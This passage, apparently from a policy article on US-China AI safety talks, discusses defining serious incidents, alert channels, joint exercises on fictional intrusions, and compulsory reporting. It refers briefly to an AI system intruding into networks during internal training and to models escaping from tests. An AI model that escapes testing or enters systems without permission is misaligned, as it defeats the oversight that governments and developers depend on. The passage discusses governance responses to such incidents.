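Experts in both countries want to begin with definitions. In October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the governments agree on what makes a risk serious and on which incidents to report. It also proposed deadlines, and consequences for a government that fails to report (Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat". It takes the phrase from Chinese state media, which had asked Washington to distinguish such threats from technological competition.

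The United States and China will find it hard to agree where security ends and competition begins. Washington treats Chinese copying of American models as a security matter, while Beijing regards American chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. The two governments could postpone that argument by defining incidents by what happens, such as an AI system entering a foreign government's network without permission. Officials could then send an alert before they knew the cause.

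Xiao proposes joint or parallel exercises based on imaginary accidents. Each team could receive the same fictional intrusion and say when it would send an alert and what it would conclude from silence. This would expose differences in their answers in a setting where nobody could retaliate. It could also show each side how its behaviour looks to the other, which ordinary incident reports would not.

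The Center for American Progress wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. It also recommends a regular working group on pacing and asks both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control. The September agreement outlined an incident channel and set a date for more talks, but included no commitment to discuss pacing.

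Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. His proposal overlaps with Bessent's plan to compare testing practices, and could lead to the joint testing discussed earlier. But a rule about releases would not cover models that companies use only internally, and the Australian intrusion happened during internal training and evaluation.

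Gong Ke suggests treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. But airlines can't easily hide a crash, whereas a company may be the only one that knows its model escaped from a test. Compulsory reporting would therefore need a way to catch companies that stay silent, such as outside evaluators with access to company records or legal protection for employees who speak up.
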